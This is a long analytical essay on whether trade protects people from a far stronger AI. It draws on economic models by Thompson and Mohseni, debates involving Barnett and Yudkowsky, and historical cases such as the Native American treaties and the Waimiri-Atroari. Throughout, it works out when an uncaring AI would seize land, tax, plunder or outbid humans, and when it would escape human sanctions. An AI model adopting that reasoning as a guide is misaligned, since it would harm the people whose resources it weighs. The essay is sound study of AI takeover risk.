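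Forming a group is itself a deal with transaction costs. The region's central banks had been asking for a solution for 20 years before the current project began. Their governments first took the issue to a meeting of economic ministers in 2019, where it stalled. At the end of 2025 the Pacific Islands Forum was still choosing a firm to study whether the payments mechanism was feasible. The process has been slow even for seven or eight governments with a shared interest and the World Bank's money. Millions of strangers would probably find it harder to organize, although AI agents might help them.

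A group also needs rules about who can join. The stand-by bank in the Pacific will serve only institutions that meet agreed compliance standards, which makes sense for the bank but may shut out those that most need help. Similarly, a standard contract for gadget-makers saves time only if the machine doesn't have to rewrite it for people who can work only at night or need different tools.

Whoever runs the intermediary may keep much of the gain. The person will work for barely more than 1 widget an hour, and the machine will pay almost 4. A broker who controls the only way to reach the machine could take most of the difference, leaving the person little better off than without the trade. A broker that the gadget-makers own together could share the gain among them, if they can afford to set one up.

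Coase's firm saves on bargaining differently: the worker does what the employer asks, within the limits of the contract, instead of negotiating each task. Coase observed in a footnote that a contract with no limits would be voluntary slavery, and he cited a legal scholar's view that no court would enforce it. Such a contract would leave the employer even less to negotiate, so saving on transaction costs is no reason to keep the limits.

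## When the ground a weaker party stands on is worth more than its services

Suppose nothing prevents the machine in the widget example from trading with the person. It has found them, speaks their language, and spends no time on instructions, deliveries or checks, so an hour of the person's gadget-making saves it the full 10.8 seconds. The machine may still get rid of the person if it has a better use for the land that feeds them.

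### Twenty seconds of land

Suppose the machine could clear the person's plot for solar panels, and the extra power would save it 20 seconds an hour compared with leaving the person alone. Trading would save it 10.8 seconds an hour. It can't do both, because the person can't live without the plot, so clearing the plot saves it 9.2 seconds an hour more than trading. If removing the person took an hour of the machine's time, it would recover that hour after about 391 hours, or just over 16 days of continuous operation.

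The person can't save the plot by asking for less in return. The 10.8-second figure is already based on the least that someone free to walk away would accept. Someone facing eviction isn't free to walk away, and might hand over the gadgets for nothing, as a kind of rent. That would be worth 14.4 seconds an hour to the machine, which is still less than 20.

The gap can also widen as the machine improves. In 20 seconds the original machine makes about 5.6 widgets, compared with the 3 widgets it gains from trade. If it becomes 100 times faster and 100 times better at using land, the plot is worth about 556 widgets an hour, while the trade is still worth 3. If the machine only thought faster and got no more out of a plot than before, the land's value would not rise in this way.

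The person can lose the plot without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a landlord owns it and rents it to the highest bidder. The original machine would pay up to 5.6 widgets an hour, but the person can't earn more than 4 by making gadgets, so the machine outbids them and they go hungry. This is why Noah Smith made an exception for energy and land in his case for human jobs. People could keep their comparative advantage and still be outbid for the land that grows their food.

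If the person owns the plot and the machine respects their title, the same numbers make them better off than gadget-making ever could. They can let the plot for up to 5.6 widgets an hour and buy food with the rent. Valuable land is a fortune if the machine has to pay for it and a danger if it doesn't. (The commenter who warned in 2010 that a strong party might convert its partner into something more useful was making the same comparison, with the partner's body in place of the land.)

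*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* treats seizing a person's energy as a gamble. In its example, the AI can make 500 cat videos with the energy that a person spends on one. If the person could make 100 videos a day and the world were going to last one day, the AI could use the person's energy to make 50,000 videos. The essay argues that the AI would try to seize that energy even with one chance in 50,000 of success, because the attempt would yield one video on average.

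But the AI could lose more than one video by trying to dispossess a person. By the essay's figures, buying 100 videos at two hamburgers each saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 more. If the attempt ends the trade, it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. A longer future doesn't change that threshold, because it multiplies the lost trade as much as the prize, though it does make one-off costs such as repairs matter less. The threshold is so low that it gives the person little protection if nothing else deters the AI.

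The essay gives some reasons why strong countries seldom reason this way about weak ones. One country is almost never better than another at everything, let alone hundreds of times better. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Governments also avoid risk and have to persuade their own citizens. An AI with a large enough lead might face none of these obstacles.

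### What happened to the horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labor became worth less than the land they used. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that horses would escape being sent to glue factories once cars arrived.

The United States had around 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, according to a participant in the online discussion of his argument. Horses could still pull a plough in 1959, but a tractor could do it for less, and a field that grew hay could grow something else.

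Owners could have brought the number of horses down this far just by breeding fewer, because the decline took 47 years, which is longer than a horse normally lives. The image of horses being sent to the glue factory is therefore misleading. The number has since recovered to about 6.65 million, more than demand for their work could support, largely because people are fond of horses and enjoy riding them.

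Horses never agreed to trade with anyone, so their decline doesn't count against the theorem, but people who couldn't refuse a machine's terms would be in the same position. Horses had no property to expropriate, and they declined because their owners stopped paying for their upkeep.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow AI researcher, expect something worse for people. *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes two of their central claims, that people are almost never the most efficient way to solve a problem and that an AI probably won't care about them even slightly. Inefficient people would still be worth something to a machine, but their inefficiency becomes dangerous when they also take up land and the machine has none of the affection that saved the riding horses.

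### Would it be cheaper to settle?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI models, thinks an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would probably negotiate. War harms the winner too, so some settlement is usually better for both sides than fighting. According to Barnett, rational parties fight anyway mainly because they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AI.

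Indifference might also work in people's favour, because an agent that doesn't need human workers has no reason to enslave them or break their strikes. But it may still want the land they occupy. In the widget example, the plot is worth 20 seconds an hour to the machine whether or not it has any use for gadgets.

A critic of Barnett accepted that an AI might well negotiate, but asked what terms it would offer. An agent has no selfish reason to give up more in a settlement than it would lose by fighting. So people could get concessions worth at most what the AI would lose by exterminating them.

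Suppose the machine no longer wants gadgets, and removing the person by force would take it 40,000 seconds, once. Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year, the whole plot is worth 200,000 seconds to the machine, so it would leave the person up to a fifth of the plot to avoid a fight. Both sides gain by not fighting, but if the person needs half the plot to grow enough food, they would still starve. Over 100,000 hours, the plot is worth 2 million seconds, and the machine would leave the person at most a fiftieth of it.

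Barnett suggested that people might still be well off with as little as 0.01% of all resources, though he didn't offer this as his best guess. The critic replied that people need a far larger share of today's resources. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, housing everyone would take over 5% of the world's land. The exact figure depends on what counts as land, since 8.2 billion people would need about 6.3 million square kilometres, which is a little over 4% of all land and about 6% of habitable land. Farming now uses 34% of all land.

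Barnett's share of one ten-thousandth would make everyone rich if people received that fraction of a galaxy after the AI had spread through space. Receiving it before then would be deadly, because a ten-thousandth of Earth's land would be more than 400 times as crowded as Bangladesh if everyone had to live on it. The critic thought an expanding AI would least want to give anything up during this early period, because each delay at the start reduces what it can eventually reach.

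To get better terms, people would have to make an AI lose more by fighting them. The critic doubted that they could. Killing people would probably take far fewer resources than supporting them, and once the AI had spread widely enough, even using every nuclear weapon on Earth might not destroy as many resources as people need to live on.

Even a good settlement might not last, because as the AI became more capable, it would lose less by breaking its promise. A device that destroyed valuable resources if the AI attacked might deter it from doing so, though the critic left open whether such a device could work. Barnett's other two conditions look easier to meet, since a capable AI should have little trouble judging human strength, and people and AIs can probably divide most of what they both want.

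Barnett himself estimated that if AI transforms the world this century, there is about a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction. The disagreement is partly about how good a bargain has to be to be reassuring. Settling takes fewer resources than war, which is a reason to expect less fighting, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side any minimum share.

### A two-billionth of the sunlight

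Some optimists reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no need for Earth. Sparing Earth would certainly be cheap for an agent that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun *d* is about 150 billion metres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

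π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Leaving a hole in the shell to keep Earth lit would cost the agent about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy.

Yudkowsky uses the same figure to argue the opposite. That share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but that gives him no reason to send it to any particular stranger. Even if he spent $77 on each of a series of things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

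Arnault might want a cookie, and might even enjoy it more than keeping $77, but he won't pay $77 if he can buy the same cookie for less elsewhere. Likewise, however big the Sun is, Earth could trade for its sunlight only by using it to make something the agent valued more than whatever the agent could make from the same light.

The argument depends on at least one agent wanting all the sunlight it can get. An AI could be content with a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky answers that nobody would stop after building such an AI. If OpenAI made one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect some ambitious AIs, but it doesn't settle whether an ambitious AI would also have some small wish to leave people alone.

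Even a very small wish to help people would be enough for an agent to leave Earth its sunlight. A ten-millionth of the agent's energy is more than 200 times what reaches Earth through the hole in the shell. Yudkowsky replies that an agent that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people run on 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food takes much more light, because crops store only a little of what falls on them.) Kindness is easy when it takes so little energy, but an agent that gains nothing by giving up the light still does slightly better by keeping it.

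The sacrifice is also that small only once the agent has collectors around the rest of the Sun. Before it leaves Earth, its mines and power stations have to go where people, farms and forests already are, and sparing them could mean giving up a large part of everything it can reach.

### Furs, then farms

Europeans and Native Americans could talk to each other and traded on a large scale. Native hunters supplied furs and deerskins in return for European goods, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, shell beads that Native people made, as legal currency. Fur traders had good reason to leave the hunters where they were, since the hunters did the work and the animals needed the forest. Farmers wanted the same forest cut down and had little need for hunters.

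Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled how the two sides chose between bargaining over land and fighting for it. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, applied the model to wars between tribes. In Benson's account, each side compares the gains from negotiating with the gains from fighting. Negotiation becomes less attractive when fighting gets easier, when talks get harder, or when the land a side could win becomes more valuable to it. If the two sides together no longer gain by negotiating, they fight, or one attacks and the other retreats.

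The side that gains more from peace can pay the other to keep it, so a deal can survive even if one side would otherwise rather fight. But an agreement has to give each side at least what it could expect to win by force. A tribe that could win little by fighting could therefore expect little from a treaty.

The historical record roughly fits the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, using Anderson and McChesney's data, reports that Native nations and the United States signed far more treaties than they fought battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties in the next three decades. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period a little earlier, at about 1830.

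One explanation is that fighting became easier for settlers who wanted the land. Until the 1840s, they usually had to do the fighting themselves or rely on a local militia. Then the United States formed a standing army for its war with Mexico, and settlers could leave the fighting to soldiers. According to The American Conservative, better weapons also made fighting easier, while clear land rights that other tribes recognized made bargaining easier.

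We can't tell from the counts how much of the change came from cheaper fighting and how much from more valuable land, because settlers were moving west throughout the period. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Anderson gave another explanation in a later book, arguing that a standing army needed someone to fight. An army with that motive might start a war even when the land wasn't worth the cost of fighting for it.

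A treaty was not necessarily a fair sale either. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) examines the terms of these treaties and concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for the land. Trade could make matters worse. The historian Anthony Wallace thought the most successful American method of acquiring land was to encourage tribes to run up large debts with traders, then obtain concessions in return.

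Legibility did little to protect the Cherokee. By 1830 they had a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own language, and they traded with their white neighbours. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the Southeast without the Cherokee government's approval. A simple count of treaties and battles would record this as a treaty, even though soldiers forced most of the nation to leave for the West three years later and thousands died.

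Most of the land seizures were expropriation, since governments and settlers knew whose land it was and set out to get it. The forced sales were close to expropriation, though they included a payment. Displacement also happened, as when farms drove away the game that hunters lived on. While furs were worth more than farmland, trade gave Europeans a reason to leave the hunters in place. Trade gave much less protection once farmers wanted the land.

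### A road and a dam in Brazil

The Waimiri-Atroari, who call themselves Kinja, live in the Amazon forest on the border between the Brazilian states of Amazonas and Roraima. They had traded with people on the Rio Negro for iron since at least the mid-19th century, according to *Waimiri-Atroari*, a reference article. They also suffered repeated attacks. In *Ação Civil Pública* (2017), Brazil's federal prosecutors, the Ministério Público Federal, describe an 1856 expedition that killed about 300 of them to open the forest to Brazil nut gatherers.

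In the late 1960s, Brazil began building a highway, the BR-174 from Manaus to Boa Vista, through the land of the Waimiri-Atroari. According to *Estudo do Componente Indígena do EIA* (2014), a study in the federal licensing file for a later power line, the state highway department then asked the government's Indian protection service to pacify the Waimiri-Atroari as fast as possible. The department also hoped that they would help clear the forest for the road.

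Gilberto Figueiredo Costa, a government agent who already had occasional contact with them, worked too slowly for the department, so Father Calleri replaced him. Calleri's expedition set out on 22 October 1968. By the end of the month, all but one of its members were dead. Lack of money then stopped work on the road for more than three years.

The army took over in 1972. FUNAI, the federal agency for indigenous affairs, recommended that workers not hunt in the area and avoid carrying guns, but the army ignored this. Costa returned to the job in 1973, and FUNAI removed him in November 1974. The army then set off dynamite and grenades in the reserve and fired machine guns to frighten the Waimiri-Atroari.

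Colonel Arruda, who commanded the army's construction battalion, refused to reroute the road just to make peace with them first, because a new route would cost the battalion too much. In January 1975 the president of FUNAI, General Ismarth de Araújo Oliveira, told the agency's council that the government's decision was irreversible and that any solution had to start from the road. The builders finished it in 1977, and 125 kilometres of it run through the present reserve.

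Contact was rare and both sides had reason to be afraid, so this case can't clearly show whether communication protects people. But better interpreters would not have reduced the cost of the detour.

| Date | Estimated population | Given in |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | About 2,000, on the Jauaperi river | *Waimiri-Atroari* |
| 1973 | 600 to 1,000 | *Waimiri-Atroari* |
| 1982–83 | About 332 | *Waimiri-Atroari* |
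| Late 1980s, at the start of the compensation programme | 374 | *Estudo do Componente Indígena do EIA* |
| About 2014 | 1,678 | *Estudo do Componente Indígena do EIA* |

The Russell Tribunal, an unofficial court that met in Rotterdam in 1980, reported a steeper decline, from 3,000 people to 600 in six years. Nobody had counted the Waimiri-Atroari before the road came, so the early figures are rough and the number of deaths is uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that most of them died.

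Sources disagree about what caused the fall. The licensing study attributes it to epidemics, contact with outsiders and the army's use of force. A 2018 article on the website of INPA, Brazil's institute for Amazon research, rejects the idea that any epidemic could explain it, and recalls that the army officer in charge of health during the construction admitted this in public. Federal prosecutors at the Ministério Público Federal say the state never officially recorded any indigenous deaths. They call what happened genocide and have asked a court to order reparations.

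The road began as displacement, because the government wanted a route to Boa Vista and the Waimiri-Atroari lived along it. Deaths from diseases that workers carried in would also fit that description. The army's use of explosives and machine guns does not, because the army used them to drive people off land it had decided to take.

Next, a tin mining company, Paranapanema, entered the territory in 1979, and in 1981 a presidential decree expropriated about a third of it for the company's benefit. In the later 1980s the company began offering royalties for permission to mine the rest, and got young leaders whom FUNAI had appointed to sign agreements. The reference article calls these agreements inequitable. This time the stronger party did engage, but with representatives whom the government had helped to choose.

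The Balbina dam was closer to pure displacement. Eletronorte, the state power company, built it to supply Manaus with electricity. In March 1986 Waimiri-Atroari leaders warned the federal government that the water would reach two of their villages, and said that nobody would leave. The reservoir flooded 30,000 hectares of their land and forced two villages to move, with about a third of the population.

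Those 30,000 hectares are about 13% of the reservoir, which covers 2,360 square kilometres and yields an average of 112 megawatts, so their share of the output is about 14 megawatts. Researchers cited in the study call the dam a historic mistake because it floods so much land for so little power. A weaker party can lose its home to a project that turns out to be worth very little, because the decision depends only on what the stronger party expects at the time.

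In 1987 Eletronorte agreed with FUNAI to fund a 25-year compensation programme that provided health care, schools and protection for the remaining land. Medical staff vaccinated everyone against the region's preventable diseases and restricted access to the reserve, because most of the fatal illnesses had come from outside. The population had probably begun to recover before the programme started, but it then grew more than fourfold.

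The Waimiri-Atroari could not refuse the dam, so the programme compensated them for a loss they had not agreed to. They had more bargaining power when the government wanted to run a power line across their land. In 2013 the parties renewed the programme on the condition that the Waimiri-Atroari sign a protocol opening the way to studies for the line. Instituto Socioambiental's *Waimiri Atroari enfrentam intenso ataque contra seus direitos* reports that Eletronorte threatened to suspend the compensation payments during the later dispute over building the line.

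## Models of an agent that can trade, take or ignore

The Brazilian government at different times took land from the Waimiri-Atroari, paid them compensation and bargained with them, and we can't tell from the record exactly why it changed course. Economic models leave out most of such a case, but they can show why a strong party would choose each option. Two recent models of AI have nearly opposite results. In one, a superintelligence with no concern for people usually has reasons not to ruin them. In the other, once AI no longer needs people, they end up worse off than they were before AI, unless it cares about them or they can do it serious damage.

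### An AI that wants zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy it or steal it. Thompson first assumes that humans are strong enough to punish theft, then makes them weaker in each successive case.

In the first case, a government can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it prefers trade to theft followed by punishment. Suppose the theft would cost humans $50 million. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs $30 million, they will do it, so the AI buys the zinc instead. If it costs $80 million, they do better to put up with the theft, so the AI steals. (A government that expected more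 thefts might punish this one at a loss to deter them, but the game is played only once.)

Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The threat to leave works on an AI that wants what people produce, because they take their skills with them. It doesn't work on an AI that wants their fields, which would benefit if they left because the fields stay behind.

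### A ruler that taxes

People with nowhere to flee face a lone ruler. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who stays in one place can do better by taxing people than by taking everything they have, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, and *T* what it gets each period by taxing. Let *s* be what it gets in each period after it has taken everything once, when people no longer try to produce much. *S* is larger than *T*, which is larger than *s*. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a unit of zinc next period is worth to the AI today, so a more patient AI has a higher δ.

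Taxing forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period. The AI taxes if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose the AI could either collect 40 tonnes of zinc a period in tax, or take 100 tonnes at once and then get 10 tonnes a period from the people it had ruined. It taxes if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 tonnes and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

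The AI never buys any zinc in this case, however patient it is. Thompson assumes that even robbing ruined people brings in more than trading with them, so a ruler that nobody can punish has no reason to trade. People's value as a source of tax protects them. By the same reasoning, a patient slave owner would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses as far as this raised their output, and would avoid torture that lowered it.

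Even an immortal AI could be impatient if it can grow quickly. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But if it can use 100 tonnes of zinc today to produce 150 tonnes by next period, a tonne next period is worth only two-thirds of a tonne now. The threshold of 0.67 therefore corresponds to growth of 50% a period, and an AI that could grow faster would rather take everything at once.

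Some safety researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the short term, since these should have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that became powerful anyway would have less reason to hold back.

Armed groups in eastern Congo faced a similar choice between taxing and plundering. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) examined what they did when demand for minerals rose. Coltan is bulky and impossible to hide, so they settled at the mines, offered protection and collected illicit customs duties. Gold is easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and taxed people there. People were better off when a militia or the Congolese army settled among them.

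The reverse happened when a Congolese military operation made it impossible for one rebel group, the FDLR, to collect taxes. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that the operation encouraged the rebels to plunder the people they had been taxing. The FDLR grew out of the forces behind the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The Becker Friedman Institute's *On the Ends of the State* describes it as one of the most brutal of 122 armed groups in the region, so its earlier restraint is hard to attribute to kindness.

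The operation cut *T* to zero in the formula. With the same *S* and *s* as before, the threshold becomes 100/90, which no discount factor can reach. An attempt to weaken a ruling AI without removing it could have the same effect.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no future income to protect. But people decide how much to produce before it acts. If they produce a lot, it takes everything. If they produce only enough to live on, it can take the little they have, leave them alone, or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later.

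Here the AI gains most from trade, less from leaving people alone, and least from robbing people who have almost nothing. The ruler, by contrast, gained more from robbing ruined people than from trade. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI after payment, and the AI can get 30 by going elsewhere, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor for the wait is at least 30/50, or 0.6.

A less patient AI ignores people. It doesn't rob them, because robbery would take energy, computing power and attention that the AI could put to better use. People survive, but only at subsistence level.

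Thompson took this case from Leeson (2007), whose *Trading with Bandits* draws on reports by about 20 European travellers in west central Africa in the second half of the 19th century. Armed caravans, most often of 70 or 80 people, went inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages that were usually weaker. The villagers kept little in stock, asked for payment in advance and sometimes took months or years to deliver. The caravan couldn't take the payment back, because it was usually in goods the villagers soon used up, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco. A trader who had paid in advance also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and stop other caravans from robbing them.

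The arrangement protected only goods that villagers could put off producing. Travellers rarely mentioned the arrangement in the first half of the century, when caravans were after slaves, but often mentioned it later, when demand had shifted to ivory, rubber and wax. It didn't protect people and cattle, because they were always there to take. When one chief couldn't repay a debt, the trader seized ten men and ten goats.

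Suppose trade on credit is worth 50 to a caravan, staying home is worth 30, and a village's cattle and people are worth 45 to a raider. Caravans with a discount factor of at least 0.9 will trade, and the rest will plunder, including those that would have stayed home if the village had been poorer. Leeson found that villages like this charged peaceful caravans a tribute, which helped cover their losses to violent ones.

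As with cattle, the owners of land can't withhold it by working less. If the land in the example were worth more than 50 to the raider, the raider wouldn't trade, however patient it was.

### If the AI can mine its own zinc

Thompson argues that an AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, but the ore is already in the ground. The African villagers could withhold rubber because the caravans relied on them to collect it, whereas an AI with mining robots would need only access to the mine, not people to extract the ore.

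Robots also change the ruler's choice. In the formula, *s* was low because ruined people produce little. If the AI can replace them with machines, *s* depends on how much those machines can produce using the people's former property. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| What the AI gets each period after taking everything (tonnes) | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
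| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | None |

Above 40 tonnes, a more patient AI has a stronger reason to do without people, because it gets more zinc without them in every future period and gives those periods more weight.

The ruler will keep taxing people only if their work is worth more to it than the land they live on. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this, though Thompson expects it to keep people worth taxing.

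It is also unclear whether people the AI ignores would keep their land. A caravan that ignored a village stayed far away, near the coast. An AI that ignores people could still build on their fields or pollute their water. Thompson recognizes that an AI that needs nothing from people could harm them in passing, and suggests that they might pay it to do less harm. The worse the harm, the stronger their incentive to pay. But by assumption, the AI doesn't need anything they produce. They could offer it some of their land, but it might be able to take that anyway.

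Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This holds within the model, but an AI that does better by replacing people could ruin them without being short-sighted. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature on AI doom that has few formal models, but not as the final word.

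### How much an AI would give up for human help

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines when people and AI will both be better off than they would be without each other. Mutualism is the biologist's term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni assumes the AI's need for people can shrink to nothing.

In the model, an AI and humans divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it produces from the whole stock with human help.

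If people receive a share *x* and help the AI, it produces κ(1 − *x*) from the rest. Its outside option is to keep everything and work without them, which yields κθ. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree only if

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

An AI will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on people. If it could produce 100 units with human help and 60 without, it would give up less than 40% of the resources. If it became a hundred times more capable, it could produce 10,000 with help and 6,000 without, and the limit would still be 40%. In this model, greater capability hurts people only if it also makes the AI less dependent on them, which Mohseni assumes it will.

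People can be as well off as before AI with a smaller share of resources, because AI helps them do more with what they have. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them. The AI will give up at most a share 1 − θ of the resources, where θ is its independence, so exchange can keep people as well off as before only if θ is below 0.8. If θ is 0.9, the AI would give up at most a tenth, half of what people need.

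People can raise the limit if they can damage the AI when talks fail. An AI that could produce 100 units and needed nothing from people would be willing to leave them the fifth they need if they could destroy 30 units of its output. But the same 30 units would be only 0.3% of the output of an AI that could produce 10,000. Like Thompson's sanctions, the threat has to grow with the AI to keep working.

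### A deal can still leave people worse off

Even an AI that depends heavily on people may not pay them well. Each side in a negotiation can count on only its outside option, and people's outside option may be worse than life before AI. If talks fail, people might lose a war, or the AI might outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose that without a deal people would be half as well off as before AI. In the version of the model where they need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before, they would accept about 7.6%. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them little more than that, if that share was enough to keep them working. This holds even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

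Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62.3% of them, some agreement would have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other. But the agreement an uncaring AI and people reached did so in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities.

In another calculation, the AI gradually became more capable, more independent and better at bargaining, while people had more to lose if talks failed. People became worse off than before AI when the AI's independence reached about 0.34, although a good deal was still possible until about 0.67.

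Competition among AIs for human help would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, where θ is an AI's independence. If θ is 0.9, rival AIs would bid at most a tenth of the resources, because an AI that bid more and won would be worse off than if it worked without people. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might bargain as a single party.

### Two towns with the same ore

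People also compete with each other. Suppose an AI needs ore that it can get from either of two towns, and the ore is worth 100 to it. Each town had a standard of living of 10 before AI but would now have only 6 without a deal. If one town asks for terms that would raise it to 50, the other can ask for 49 and win the contract. They undercut each other until the winner and the loser both end up with 6, which leaves them worse off than before AI even though the AI badly needs the ore.

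Mohseni proves that this happens whenever identical groups compete to supply the same thing, however much the AI depends on it. To do better, the towns would have to sell jointly, or one of them would have to offer something the AI couldn't get elsewhere.

Control of a resource the AI depends on may not help everyone. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control such resources, including computing and its supply chain. They stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if it cares nothing for them. When its independence is only 0.5, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI cares a good deal about human welfare. This gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail.

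Mohseni uses these results to reply to Noah Smith's argument that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what the AI produces, so the AI's independence is below 1. But people stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need. They can capture that value only if the AI can't get the same help from somebody else. The person in the widget example who can't earn enough to eat fails the first condition. Even someone whose work was worth 10 widgets could fail the second if other people offered to do it for 3.

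### When prices cannot fall

In one model by Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), people and stronger AIs don't trade with each other at all. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* follows a fixed amount of money as it circulates among buyers and sellers. Each agent decides what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction on other agents'. An agent recovers money spent on others' products only if others buy from it. Agents care about their long-run satisfaction, which depends on how much money they hold and what they buy with it.

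The absence of trade is always an equilibrium. If everyone buys only from themselves, no agent can do better by being the first to buy from someone else, because the money would never return.

Trade between two agents can also be an equilibrium, but only if the gains are large. If both spend all their money on each other's products, each ends up with half of the total. If one instead bought only its own products while the other kept buying from it, the first would end up with all the money. Trade is therefore worthwhile only if each gets at least twice as much satisfaction per dollar from the other's products as from its own.

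Cai and colleagues then consider two humans and two AIs, where every buyer gets more satisfaction per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs therefore never buy from the humans, and the humans would run out of money if they kept buying from the AIs. In every equilibrium, neither group buys anything from the other.

Prices can't adjust in this model, which is why the result seems to contradict Ricardo. A dollar spent on a seller's products always gives a buyer the same satisfaction, so the humans can't win customers by charging less. In the widget example, by contrast, the person can lower the price of gadgets until the machine does better by buying them than by making them.

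The result is therefore only weak evidence that people and AIs will stop trading in general, but it could apply where something keeps prices from falling, such as the cost of a worker's food and shelter. The humans in the model can still trade with each other because the AIs cannot take their land or goods. If AIs could take them, that might harm people more than losing AIs as customers.

### Why the models disagree

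Thompson's tax-collecting ruler behaves much like an AI with nearly all the bargaining power in Mohseni's model. Both leave people little more than they need to keep producing. But Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI. A population that worked for an AI ruler at half its former standard of living would avoid catastrophe by Thompson's standard but still be worse off than before AI.

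Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether the AI will go on needing people. Thompson assumes that its income falls if they stop producing, while Mohseni assumes that its need for them shrinks as it becomes more capable. If the AI in Thompson's model can earn at least as much without people as it collects from them in tax, it takes everything, however patient it is. Conversely, Mohseni's model gives good results for people if the AI continues to depend on them. Exchange left both sides better off in 99.6% of combinations when the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from a failed deal were all low, and in 4.1% when all three were high.

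Neither model shows which assumption is right. Mohseni says that the AI's dependence would end if it could do all human work and robots could run the supply chain for computing, but grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing. In biology, at least one partner has become unnecessary. Mitochondria, which descend from bacteria, have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Most of the horse population also disappeared after people found other ways to do the work of horses. Mohseni accepts that an AI with no need for people might leave them alone, but only if it doesn't want their resources either.

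The two models also differ on patience, which protects people in Thompson's model because a patient ruler preserves its future income. In Mohseni's model, patience is part of the AI's bargaining power, which reduces people's share. Both effects could occur together, since a patient AI might take care to keep the people it needs and also hold out until they agreed to work for less.

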